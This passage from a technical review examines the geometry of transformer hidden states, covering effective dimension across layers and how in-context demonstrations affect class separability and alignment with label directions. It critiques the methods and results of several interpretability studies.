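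They then used this profile to design a model with larger experts in the deeper blocks, while keeping the compute per layer nearly constant. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 52.0% for the smaller model and 56.9% for the larger one, compared with 51.4% and 56.0% for the best design with experts of the same size throughout. The profile was therefore a useful guide, but deeper layers may benefit from larger experts for reasons unrelated to the dimension of their inputs.

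### Splitting the state around the predicted token

Near-neighbour estimates don't show which directions the states vary along. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, addresses this by dividing each hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

h = P + D + S + F

P is the component of h along the unembedding vector of the token the model finally predicts. Guda subtracts P from every prompt's state and finds the principal directions of the remainders. D is the component along the first few of these directions, where the number of directions is the participation ratio rounded to a whole number. Guda then repeats the procedure on what is left to get S. F is the rest, which covers about 99% or more of the available directions. The vector that defines P differs between prompts but stays the same at every layer.

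Guda applied this to eighteen models (ten instruction-tuned and eight base) from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The main prompt set had 14 questions, such as "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", each with a one-token answer and phrased in 16 ways. A second set had 96 story openings, and a third mixed several languages, code and mathematics.

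On the 14 questions, the instruction-tuned models had an average effective dimension of about 4 in D and 10.5 in S. Adding one for P gives a total under 20 in each of these models, although their widths ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. D's dimension, averaged over five depths, did not correlate significantly with width. It also varied little with depth (standard deviation 0.3 to 2.1). The effective dimension of F was between 33 and 65. On the story openings, D's dimension was higher, ranging from 5.9 to 23.4.

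Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface" and describes them as close to the prediction. In a blog post about the work, Guda explains that "proximity" refers to a part's rank by variance after P is removed. The method therefore selects D and S for their high variance, not for their effect on the next token, and both are perpendicular to the predicted token's vector.

The low total may also be due in large part to the prompts. If each question shifts the hidden state in its own way, and each of the four two-way wording choices adds its own fixed shift, the centred states would span at most 13 + 4 = 17 directions, whatever the model's width. Guda's follow-up tests fit this explanation. Adding clutter or changing the wording barely affected the dimension, but including more distinct questions, with the total number of prompts fixed, raised it substantially.

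Guda also reports that the predicted token's vector lies about 84–87° from the main directions of variance. This is weak evidence that models learn to keep the two apart, because nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89° from any given axis.

### The low-variance remainder

The variation in F is spread thinly over thousands of directions, but F is essential to the model's output. Guda shuffled F's coordinates and randomly flipped their signs at an early layer, which preserved F's length but destroyed its direction. The next-token probabilities moved by 2.85 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.05 for a random rotation of D. Halving F without changing its direction also moved them by about 0.05. Each direction in D matters more than each direction in F, so the large effect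 comes from disturbing thousands of F's directions together.

Another possible reason for the size of this effect is that shuffling F destroys most of the content that all the prompts share, as well as the small differences between them. Guda subtracts the average state before computing the principal directions, so they describe differences between prompts. But the average is still part of each hidden state, and whatever part of it lies outside P, D and S goes into F. The test doesn't show which loss matters more.

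In a second experiment, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within a smaller part of the state, at about 70% of the network's depth, every time the model generated a token. The table gives averages over the ten instruction-tuned models on the story openings.

| Part rotated | Tokens before the first change | Share with a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| S | 5.6 | 8.8% |
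| Highest-variance part of F | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| 12 random directions | 22.9 | 1.5% |

In a different kind of response, the model might, for example, comment on a story opening instead of continuing the story. Guda concludes that D influences how the model frames its response, while S and the top of F influence what comes next in the text. The size of the disturbance could instead explain part of the pattern, because rotating a high-variance part moves the state further than rotating the 12 random directions used as a control, which match only the number of directions.

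The clearest evidence that low-ranked directions can matter comes from changes during generation. Guda found the directions along which F changes most from one generated token to the next, and rotated within 64 of them (10 in Mistral 7B). This made 92.3% of the outputs incoherent. These directions rank low in comparisons of different prompts at their last token, but they vary a great deal as a model writes.

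Guda was surprised to find that, within F, prompts from the same group were usually less similar to each other than to prompts from other groups. This result may also have a simpler explanation. If D and S absorb the differences between the group averages, the deviations left within each group must sum to zero, so their average similarity is negative, while the average between groups is zero. For deviations of equal length, the average within-group cosine is −1/15 in groups of 16, −1/7 in groups of 8 and −1/3 in groups of 4. Guda's three prompt sets have groups of these sizes, and the effect in the highest-variance part of F grows in the same order, from 0.15 to 0.25 to 0.44. Guda attributes the growth to the greater diversity of the prompts.

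Finally, Guda didn't repeat the analysis with a random vector or another token's vector in place of the predicted token's, so it is unknown whether the structure depends on the prediction.

### A dip in the middle and a rise at the end

Oskin measured the participation ratio of the residual stream in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, trained on web text. Nine training runs differed only in their random seed, and five produced usable models. In those five, the ratio dropped to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. The figure of about 25 in the previous section applies to the whole phase before the prediction settles. The failed runs had different profiles. One had a ratio between 1 and 5 in its early layers, and another's ratio rose above 130 in the middle of the network.

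Oskin also used the logit lens to compare the output of each attention and feed-forward block with the model's final prediction. Attention outputs were 75–96° from the prediction at every layer. Feed-forward outputs were about 85° from it for most of the network, but the angle fell to about 55° over the last four layers. On average, the final answer became the top-ranked token and remained so from layer 9.2, though for 39% of tokens this happened only at the last layer.

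The late layers mostly add new content to the hidden states. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation of the earlier states accounts for only 38% of the change, and the states grow 1.74 times longer, whereas a rotation would leave their length unchanged. The participation ratio rises at the same time. A likely reason is that the final states in running text have to distinguish between many possible next tokens.

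Oskin's explanation for the angles rests on an intervention, unlike most of the evidence in this section. Attention averages information from different tokens, so averaging along the prediction directions could blur their predictions together. Turning the vectors that attention averages by 10° towards the prediction increased the model's error 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. Without the averaging across tokens, the ratio was only 1.05. This is good evidence that models benefit from keeping the averaged content away from the prediction, but it doesn't explain how many dimensions that content occupies.

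### Why the profiles differ

| Source | States | Measure | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Averages over a whole protein or image | TwoNN | Early peak, then a plateau or shallow second peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of short passages | GRIDE | Main peak in early-to-middle layers for most models |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of multiple-choice questions | Three near-neighbour estimators | Hump in feed-forward outputs, smoother residual stream |
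| Wang and colleagues | Inputs to each block | TwoNN | Middle-to-deep peak, mild decline |
| Guda | Last token of 14 questions in 16 wordings | Participation ratio of D | Little change with depth |
| Oskin | Residual stream on web text | Participation ratio | Dip in the middle, highest at the end |

All the humps come from near-neighbour estimators. Such estimates can rise or fall while a variance-based measure moves in the opposite direction, as Basile and colleagues found in vision transformers. The choice of measure may explain the contrast between Oskin's profile and the others, although the models and prompts also differ.

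The measured dimension also depends on which states are used. An average over a whole sequence describes its overall content, while a last-token state in a language model also has to support a prediction of the next token. That prediction is one of a few letters for multiple-choice questions but can be almost any word in running text, so the same model could reasonably have a low final-layer dimension on the questions and a high one on web text.

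### Effective depth

Effective dimension describes the spread of states within a single layer. It is separate from effective depth, which counts how many of a model's layers are distinguishable from one another. Two models could both have an effective dimension of 6 at every layer, even if one passed its states on unchanged and the other rearranged them each time.

Valeriani and colleagues found that consecutive layers on the plateau of the larger protein models shared over 90% of each protein's nearest neighbours, compared with about half in the first 40% of the network. Judged by neighbours, the plateau contains few distinct layers, but the count depends on the criterion. Oskin found that the directions representing concepts turn together by about 29° per layer. A pure rotation changes the coordinates but preserves every distance and the dimension, so layers that differ only by a rotation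 would be distinct when compared by coordinates but the same when compared by neighbours.

### Explaining the rise and the fall

Part of the rise is unavoidable when all the prompts end with the same token. If every question finishes with "Answer:", the last token has the same embedding in every prompt, apart from any positional information. The last-token states can differ only after attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so their dimension must start near zero. This could explain much of the early rise on task prompts without any special expansion phase.

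It can't explain the whole peak on ordinary text, where the last words differ. The shuffled passages and untrained models are good evidence that the peak on ordinary text depends on learned processing of language, but weaker evidence that it consists of abstract meaning. In shuffled text, the earlier words help little in predicting the next one, so the last state may mostly reflect the last word. The peak would then show how much context the state contains, whether or not that context is abstract.

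Guda suggests that the range of dimensions near the output is narrow because models read out the prediction through a single linear map and so must protect it from unrelated variation. But that map has an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary, and together these vectors can cover thousands of directions. Only the choice between a few particular tokens involves just a few directions. Guda acknowledges that the argument doesn't predict the observed dimensions, and leaves the explanation open in the blog post.

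The later fall in dimension has at least two possible causes. A model may remove variation it no longer needs, as Valeriani and colleagues propose. It may also enlarge a few directions until they dominate the distances between neighbouring states. With a limited number of prompts, this lowers a near-neighbour estimate of dimension even if the variation in other directions is unchanged. These alternatives are the same as filtering and amplification, but here they arise without any demonstrations.

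## How demonstrations separate and align the query states

Demonstrations could raise a model's accuracy by pushing the hidden states of different classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, further apart. They could also align the difference between the classes with the label direction, which determines the model's answer. Yang and colleagues measured both effects at every layer of seven models. They found that the states are nearly as separable without demonstrations as with them, and that the gain in accuracy comes mainly from better alignment with the labels. They also conclude that later layers produce this alignment by filtering out irrelevant meanings, but their measurements support this claim much less than the one about alignment.

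### The separability theorem

Take n queries whose correct label is either A or B, and let h be the final hidden state of one of them. For a unit vector w, the separability S(w) is the fraction of queries on the correct side of the boundary perpendicular to w. An A query is on the correct side if w·h ≥ 0, and a B query if w·h < 0. The maximum separability S* is the largest value of S(w) over all directions w. The theorem is

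accuracy ≤ S*

The proof is short. If the model answers an A query correctly, A has the highest score of any token, so u(A)·h ≥ u(B)·h and therefore (u(A) − u(B))·h ≥ 0. If it answers a B query correctly, (u(A) − u(B))·h < 0, with ties going to A. Every correctly answered query is thus on the correct side of the boundary perpendicular to the label direction. Accuracy is at most the separability along that direction, which is at most S*. (The printed proof has an inequality the wrong way round where it moves from two tokens to the full vocabulary, but the theorem is correct.)

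Accuracy equals S* when two conditions hold. The first, output alignment, is that for every query one of the two labels outscores every other token in the vocabulary. The second, directional alignment, is that the label direction is also a direction of maximum separation.

Suppose two positive queries have the states (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two negative ones have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The horizontal axis separates the two classes perfectly, so S* is 100%. The model can get all four queries right if the label direction is horizontal, but at most half if it is vertical. Even with a horizontal label direction, it gets none right if another token, such as "good", outscores both labels on every query.

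Llama2-70B's average accuracy rose from 0.24% zero-shot to 80.57% with eight demonstrations. A zero-shot score so far below random guessing, like Llama 3.2-1B's 4.5% on SST-2, means that in nearly all the failures the model answered with tokens outside the label set. Much of the 80-point gain therefore comes from learning which words to answer with, and a smaller part from learning which of those words is correct.

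The theorem's S* is also not very informative in practice. Any n linearly independent states can be separated perfectly, however they are labeled, because the equations w·h = 1 for A and w·h = −1 for B always have a solution. Yang and colleagues tested at most 1,000 queries per dataset, and the models have between 2,048 and 8,192 coordinates per state, so S* was probably 100% at almost every layer. Their experiments instead use a separability score, which is the accuracy of a logistic classifier trained on half of the states and tested on the other half. This score measures how well the separation carries over to new queries, but it isn't a strict upper bound on the model's accuracy.

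For more than two labels, Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound using the maximum separability of each pair of labels, and they average their measures over pairs. This bound is looser because it counts a query as partly correct when the correct label outscores only some of the wrong ones. With six labels, outscoring four of the five wrong ones adds 0.8 to the bound's count but nothing to the accuracy. With three or more labels, the stated conditions for equality can hold only if the model answers every query correctly.

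### Measuring alignment

The direction of maximum separation is intractable to compute exactly, so Yang and colleagues use several approximate measures. In the table, v is the label direction scaled to length 1.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output alignment | Share of queries the logit lens answers correctly at that layer | Doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a token outside the label set |
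| Singular alignment | Cosine between v and the closer of the top two principal directions, ignoring sign | Ignores which class is on which side |
| Variance-based | Share of the states' variance that lies along v | Counts variation along v that is unrelated to the correct label |
| Mean-based | Gap between the class means along v, divided by the spread within classes along v | Ignores how much the states vary in other directions |
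| Composite | Variance-based × mean-based | A rise can come from either factor |

The mean-based measure is the most closely related to accuracy. If two equally common classes are normally distributed along v with the same spread, the best threshold gives 69% accuracy when the measure is 1 and 84% when it is 2. The paper describes the variance-based measure as a proportion, but the formula in its appendix doesn't divide by the total variance. Without that division, the measure would rise whenever the state vectors grew longer.

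The last four measures don't change if every state moves by the same amount along v, so they can miss errors that such a shift causes. Suppose the positive queries are close to +3 along v and the negative ones are close to +1. The classes are far apart in the right direction, but the model answers "positive" every time. Only output alignment would detect this error.

Such biases do occur. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied two-label tasks in three models with 3–4 billion parameters and found about two dozen heads that push against the most recent label. Removing these heads left the model biased towards that label.

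Variance along v can also come from the demonstrations. Among eight demonstrations drawn at random from two equally common labels, the number of positive ones has a standard deviation of 1.4. If each query gets its own draw and the state moves towards the label that is more common in that draw, the variance-based measure rises without any gain in accuracy.

### Separability first, alignment later

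The seven models were Llama2-7B, 13B and 70B, Llama3-8B and 70B, and Gemma-2B and 7B. Three of the six datasets involve labelling a short text: SST-2, SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences) and TREC (six types of question). The other three (SNLI, RTE and CB) are natural language inference datasets, where the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. Few-shot prompts had eight randomly chosen demonstrations unless stated otherwise.

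Yang and colleagues ran the three models with more than 10 billion parameters in 4-bit versions, which store each weight less precisely. The main results come from one of these, Llama2-70B. Lower precision adds small errors to the hidden states, but it is unlikely to have caused the overall pattern, because the four smaller models showed the same pattern without 4-bit weights.

In Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers, the separability score rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, and it was similar with and without demonstrations. The directional alignment measures were low in the early layers under both conditions. They then all rose sharply at about the same depth with demonstrations, but rose much less without them. With demonstrations, the effective dimension rose at first and began to fall as alignment improved, whereas it kept rising through the whole network in the zero-shot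 condition.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a two-stage process. The layer at which the transition between stages occurs varies widely between datasets, which the average curves don't show. It comes at about layer 19 for TREC, layer 21 for SST-2 and layer 52 for SUBJ, judging by when words related to the labels first appear among the principal directions.

The measures are not independent, so the simultaneous change in their curves is weaker confirmation than it seems. A single geometric change can produce the whole pattern. If a layer moves the two class means apart along v, the variance-based, mean-based and composite measures all rise, and the effective dimension can fall.

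The zero-shot rise in effective dimension, like the late rise in Oskin's models, may reflect the many words that could plausibly come next. Demonstrations reduce the plausible continuations to a few labels, so the final states need fewer directions.

*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) similarly distinguishes two ways a prompt could help. It treats the states of all sentences with the same label as a cloud of points, and considers both how separable the clouds are and how well the model's readout lines up with them.

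Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, repeated the main comparison with simpler measures on SST-2, TREC and AG-News, a dataset of news topics. They also found that separability peaks in the early-to-middle layers, while alignment sharpens only in the final layers. They measured alignment as the cosine between a hidden state and the correct label's unembedding vector. This cosine would also rise if a state moved equally towards both labels, so the replication confirms that the states approach the label words late, but not that they approach the correct one.

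Choraria and colleagues interpret early separability as a sign that the model processes the context before the query. The zero-shot curves are evidence against this, since separability rises just as early when the prompt contains no demonstrations.

### More demonstrations, closer ones and symbols

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 24 in steps of four. From 4 to 24, separability hardly changed, while alignment and the effective dimension changed steadily, with alignment improving and the dimension falling. Accuracy rose along with alignment. These results are good evidence against the idea that more examples help mainly by making the classes easier to tell apart.

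In another experiment, each query's demonstrations were the training examples whose states were nearest to the query's own. This also raised accuracy and alignment and lowered the effective dimension. However, part of the gain may come from the model repeating the most common label in the prompt rather than making better use of the query. Examples with similar states often have the same label, so the most common label is likely to be correct.

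The most informative change was replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as @ for "negative" and # for "positive". Accuracy fell, and the late rise in alignment was so weak that the curves resembled the zero-shot ones. But the effective dimension still rose and then fell, as with ordinary labels.

Here, effective dimension fell with little improvement in alignment, so the states must have concentrated along directions other than the label directions. This undermines Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a fall in effective dimension reflects states concentrating along the label directions.

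The principal directions suggest what the states concentrate on. On SNLI with symbol labels, "False" appeared among the tokens for the top ten directions at layer 24, but the symbols appeared only at layer 45. Words and symbols then both stayed in the lists up to the final layers. Yang and colleagues propose that the original meanings compete with the symbols, which lowers accuracy. They also describe the true labels as suddenly dominant at layer 24, which is too strong, because the nine tokens listed there besides "False" are unrelated to the task.

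### Retained and filtered directions

To find out what the later layers do to the states, Yang and colleagues compared the principal directions of consecutive layers. They centred the states at layers ℓ − 1 and ℓ and found all the principal directions at each. They then projected each direction r from layer ℓ − 1 onto the space spanned by the directions at layer ℓ and measured the length of the projection. This length is 1 if r lies in that space and 0 if r is perpendicular to it. They call the directions with the largest lengths retained and those with the smallest filtered.

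They then multiplied each direction by the unembedding matrix and took the highest-scoring token. The table gives some of the tokens for Llama2-70B.

| Dataset and layer | Retained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| SUBJ, layer 54 | objective, subject, humor, description | Kant, Werner, desert, Fall |
| TREC, layer 50 | person, location, date, description | Gordon, Chinese, Grace, prototype |
| SNLI, layer 50 | false, probable, uncertain, neutral | prepared, umble, Bras, Maj |
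| SUBJ, layer 80 | plot, observation, verb, Guillaume | subject, humor, emot, Type |
| TREC, layer 80 | description, origin, Type, Heidel | number, list, weather, poll |

In most layers after the transition, the retained directions give label words or words related to the task. In the last layer the pattern partly reverses, and "subject" is among the filtered tokens for SUBJ. For TREC, the last layer filters out the label "number" but retains "description".

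Yang and colleagues connect the reversal to a slight drop in logit-lens accuracy in the final layers. They cite earlier evidence that late layers tend to encode common, uninformative tokens, which could interfere with the labels. Another possible cause is that the last layers add a lot to the states, as the late layers of Oskin's small models did. A large addition can change even the important directions.

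The filtered tokens at the middle layers are mostly names and word fragments with no common theme. A random direction would probably give similar tokens, so the lists don't show that the model removed any particular meaning. The tokens also depend on the sign of each principal direction, which is arbitrary.

More seriously, the method can classify a direction as filtered when nothing has been removed. Suppose three prompts have the centred states (10, 1, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (−10, 1, 0), so their principal directions are the first two axes. The next layer adds 10, −20 and 10 to their third coordinates and changes nothing else. The new states vary along the first axis and along (0, 1, 10). Projecting the second axis onto this new space gives a vector of length 0.10, so the second axis counts as filtered, even though every state's second coordinate is unchanged.

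Directions with low variance are the easiest to displace in this way, so any sizeable update, even a random one, would tend to retain the high-variance directions and "filter" the rest. The method also doesn't account for changes in variance, so a direction whose variance falls a thousandfold still counts as fully retained if it lies in the space that the new states span. The analysis shows that task-related directions persist from layer to layer, but it can't show that the layers subtract the others.

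### Keeping only ten directions

If low-variance directions interfere with the answer, removing them should help. Yang and colleagues tested this by centring the states at a given layer, keeping only their components along the top ten principal directions and adding the mean back. They then applied the unembedding matrix, skipping the later layers.

This rank-10 truncation raised the accuracy of Llama2-70B's direct readout by more than 10 percentage points, especially in the layers soon after the transition. In all the models, truncation helped more on the text-labelling datasets than on the inference ones. The researchers suggest that inference tasks involve more complex meanings, which are harder to represent with ten directions. In Llama2-70B's final layers, accuracy still improved on SST-2, SUBJ, TREC and SNLI, but not on RTE or CB.

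They also tried keeping one, two or five directions. On two-label datasets, keeping fewer directions sometimes worked better, and in some cases a single direction was enough to preserve or improve accuracy. With three labels, keeping only one or two directions could reduce accuracy in the later layers, and with TREC's six labels it reduced accuracy at every layer. This fits the geometry, because two class means always lie on a line, while six can span up to five dimensions.

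The experiment is a more direct test than the token lists, but the gain has at least two possible sources. Truncation may remove components that favour irrelevant words in particular queries. It also brings every state closer to the mean, and the mean may favour the label words. Suppose the intact states at some layer give 20% accuracy on a balanced two-label dataset. Replacing every state with the mean would give the same answer to every query. If that answer were one of the labels, accuracy would rise to 50%, even though the states would contain no information about the query. Yang and colleagues don't report this rank-zero comparison, or one with ten random directions.

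The truncation also depends on the whole batch of test queries, which supplies the mean and the principal directions. It doesn't use the correct labels, but a model answering one prompt has no access to the hidden states of hundreds of others. Calculating the mean and directions from a separate set of queries would be a fairer test. Because the later layers never process the truncated states, the gain doesn't show that truncation would improve the model's final answers.

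### Removing attention heads

Yang and colleagues next looked for the heads responsible for the two stages. They scored every head on 50 queries from each dataset. The previous-token score sums the attention from each token to the one before it. The induction score sums the attention from the final colon to the labels of the eight demonstrations. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 10% of heads on each score, and did the same to an equal number of random heads for comparison. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets.

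| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Llama2-13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama2-70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
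| Gemma-7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |

Removing previous-token heads from Llama2-70B greatly reduced separability, along with the mean-based and composite measures, which depend on the distance between the classes. Removing induction heads left separability mostly intact but severely reduced every alignment measure. The researchers conclude that previous-token heads bring the query's meaning into the last token's state, and that induction heads then copy label information from the demonstrations, which aligns the state with the labels.

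The comparison with random heads is convincing for Llama2-70B, where removing them lowered performance by only 1.4 points. In four of the other models, it lowered performance by 27 to 38 points, so part of the damage there comes from removing a tenth of the heads, regardless of which ones. Removing the targeted heads was still far more harmful in every model.

Setting a head's output to zero can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reduced this problem in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by replacing each head's output with its average. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which they identified by measuring how much each head affects the answer when the demonstrations have shuffled labels. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector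 heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

This doesn't directly contradict the results in the table, because the two studies define induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt looked for heads that continue repeated sequences of random tokens, while Yang and colleagues selected any head that attends strongly to the demonstration labels, which may include many function-vector heads. It is safer to conclude that heads attending to the labels produce the alignment, whether or not they are induction heads in the usual sense.

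Repeating the removals with zero-shot prompts supports the two-stage account. Removing previous-token heads lowered both separability and alignment, while removing induction heads changed almost nothing because there were no labels to copy. Previous-token heads therefore seem to help the model process any text, which explains why separability depends so little on demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues also tested prompts in which no demonstration had the query's label. They wrote a dataset of 180 famous people in six professions and used 90 of them as queries. Llama2-70B's accuracy was 57.78% with all heads in place, 37.78% without induction heads and 1.11% without previous-token heads. Simple copying can't supply a missing label, so the 20-point drop without induction heads suggests that they also convey what kind of word the answer should be. Which type of head mattered more varied between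 models. Llama3-8B's accuracy was lower without induction heads (6.67%) than without previous-token heads (15.56%), and in two other models each removal reduced accuracy to zero.

### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Alignment with the labels combines two abilities: recognising that the answer is "positive" or "negative" rather than some other word, and choosing the right one. In a follow-up study, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads for each ability. Recognition heads are those whose output has the largest component within the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. Choice heads (task-learning heads in the paper) are those for which the largest share of that component favours the correct label over the wrong ones.

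Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of choice heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still labels. The first result follows partly from how the researchers selected the heads, since removing the heads that contribute most to the label scores should make the labels less likely.

The induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the choice heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in roughly the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for choice. This explains why removing induction heads reduces accuracy almost to zero rather than to the level of random guessing between labels. It also fits the zero-shot scores, which are far below that level.

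A steering experiment by Yang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They averaged the induction heads' outputs over 50 few-shot prompts, summed them into a single vector and added it to every zero-shot state at layer 30 of Llama2-70B. Accuracy rose substantially, but adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the effective dimension, the separability or any of the four directional measures at that layer. The vector must have helped by moving all the states towards the label words, or by changing how later layers processed the states.

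Gao and Gao traced more precisely how label information travels through the model. They moved selected activations from one prompt to another that was identical except that all the labels were swapped. In Qwen3-4B, the content that heads in layers 21–29 can copy from the label tokens accounted for 86% of the resulting change in the model's preference. This is strong causal evidence that label information reaches the query from the demonstrations, as Cho, Kato and colleagues also describe.

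Even with demonstrations, the alignment remains imperfect. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a method that assigns each query to the class with the nearest average final state, computed from a separate calibration set, instead of using label scores. Across six models and ten datasets, this method beat those based on label scores by about 20–50%. The states therefore contain usable information about the correct class that the label direction does not capture. The theorem allows this gap between accuracy and separability.

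All these results concern classification, and the theorem applies only when each label is a single token. A longer answer depends on a sequence of hidden states, and an open-ended task has no fixed set of label directions. Yang, Cho and Inoue also tested an open-ended task, in which the model wrote a short positive or negative film review. They steered zero-shot prompts with the outputs of each type of head, and another language model rated the reviews for sentiment and coherence. The choice heads helped much more than the recognition heads, the opposite of the result in classification. Recognising the label words may therefore be important only in tasks with a short list of permitted answers.

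## Whether demonstrations raise or lower dimension

Yang and colleagues found that effective dimension fell as the number of demonstrations grew from 4 to 24, but two other studies found that intrinsic dimension rises over the first few demonstrations. Their results also differ on whether the dimension is higher with demonstrations or after fine-tuning (training the model's weights further on examples of the task). The studies measured different layers and grouped the hidden states differently, which explains part of the conflict. Another likely cause is that prompts with different demonstrations produce different states even for the same query.

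### The rise over the first few demonstrations

Janapati and Ji gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B between 0 and 20 demonstrations on three datasets. MMLU and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, from exams and about everyday situations respectively, and the task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence answers a given question. For each setting they ran 5,000 prompts, used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last-token states at every layer, and averaged the estimates over the layers. The average generally rose as demonstrations were added, with some fluctuation, then levelled off or fell beyond about 5 to 10 demonstrations.

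The peak in dimension coincided with the best or nearly the best accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Janapati and Ji therefore suggest that the peak could indicate how many demonstrations are enough. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the peak came at five demonstrations, about where accuracy stopped improving. But accuracy usually levels off, so several numbers of demonstrations would count as nearly the best. Finding the peak also takes as many runs of the model as measuring accuracy, though it doesn't require labels for the queries.

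Each prompt had its own random sample from 1,000 training examples, so some prompts shared demonstrations. Janapati and Ji suspected that this overlap made the states artificially similar and so made the dimension level off. They repeated the experiment on larger datasets, including AG News and QNLI, and used each demonstration in only one prompt. The dimension still rose and then levelled off. Overlap was small even in the original experiment, where two prompts with 20 demonstrations each shared an average of 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 demonstrations.

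They hypothesize that more demonstrations make the task clearer and so make the states for different inputs more similar. The control doesn't test the opposite possibility, that giving every prompt different demonstrations makes the states artificially different.

### Middle layers and final layers

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, also found that demonstrations raised the dimension. They ran six Llama and Mistral models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 9,181 MMLU questions from 57 subjects. They estimated dimension with GRIDE, using the distances to each state's 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension was 2.5 after the first attention block and peaked around layer 16 of 32, at 14 with no demonstrations and 16.5 with five.

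Demonstrations had a different effect in the later layers. In every condition, the dimension fell sharply over the three layers after the peak. It then kept falling towards the output with demonstrations, but rose again without them. Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast using the participation ratio, so the choice of estimator is unlikely to be the cause. Joshi and colleagues report that more demonstrations make both the rise and the fall across layers steeper.

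The earlier explanation for a late zero-shot rise, that many next words are plausible, is less convincing here than for the film reviews. Llama 3 8B answered 62.1% of all MMLU test questions correctly without demonstrations and 65.1% with five, so it usually predicted a letter even without them.

The difference between layers doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. Janapati and Ji found that with five or more demonstrations, the dimension was higher than in the zero-shot condition at every layer, including the last ones.

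### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Janapati and Ji compared demonstrations with fine-tuning on eight datasets, adding Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to the two earlier models. The dimension was higher with five or more demonstrations than after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which left the dimension close to its zero-shot value. But the fine-tuned models were more accurate on every dataset. On SST-2, they averaged 94.4%, compared with 83.2% with ten demonstrations.

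In contrast, Doimo and colleagues found a higher dimension after fine-tuning than with demonstrations. The peak dimension of Llama 3 8B was 21 after fine-tuning and 16.5 with five demonstrations, although the two methods were about equally accurate. Both studies tested this model on MMLU, so differences in model or dataset can't explain the disagreement.

The amount of fine-tuning might explain the two studies' different results. Janapati and Ji made four passes through 1,000 examples, or about 250 updates to the weights. Doimo and colleagues made six passes through 1,439 examples, or about 540 updates, at twice the learning rate. Their model answered 94.8% of its training questions correctly but only 64.8% of the test questions. In a separate experiment with 15 passes, Janapati and Ji found that the dimension generally rises in the later stages of fine-tuning. The longer training used by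 Doimo and colleagues could therefore have raised their fine-tuned model's dimension above the few-shot value.

The choice of demonstrations may also have contributed. Doimo and colleagues drew their demonstrations from a set with only five questions per subject. If they used demonstrations from the same subject as the query, as is usual for MMLU, all the five-shot prompts in a subject contained the same five demonstrations, perhaps in different orders. Janapati and Ji drew a new random sample for each prompt, which would add more variation to the few-shot states.

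Doimo and colleagues also found that in the early layers of Llama 3 8B, clusters of hidden states matched the 57 subjects much better with five demonstrations than with none (a score of 0.82 compared with less than 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match). They take this as a sign that the model recognises the subject earlier and more accurately. Shared demonstrations could also affect this result, because identical demonstrations would make the states within a subject more similar even if the states contained no new information about the query.

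### Dimension within each class

*The Geometry of Prompting* measures the participation ratio within each class and then averages over classes. Its main dataset has 500 test sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each sentence has a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five categories of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the within-class dimension of the last-token states fell as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 40. Having only 100 sentences per category biases the values downwards, but the sample size is the same in every condition, so the direction of the change is probably reliable.

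In the earlier two-class example, the pooled ratio fell only because the class means moved apart. The new result shows that in real models it also falls for other reasons.

However, the within-class dimension also fell when the demonstrations were for a different task. For example, demonstrations labeled by sentiment lowered the dimension within each topic. In the final layers, adding more demonstrations for a different task made the original categories harder to separate, so a lower within-class dimension doesn't mean the classes are easier to tell apart.

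A likely explanation is that each topic contains sentences with all five sentiments. If the demonstrations move the sentiments apart, a few directions account for most of the variance within every topic, and the ratio falls without any loss of content. Something similar could happen when the classes match the demonstrated task, because a class defined by the correct answers still contains sentences that the model labels incorrectly or with low confidence, and these could spread out along the label directions.

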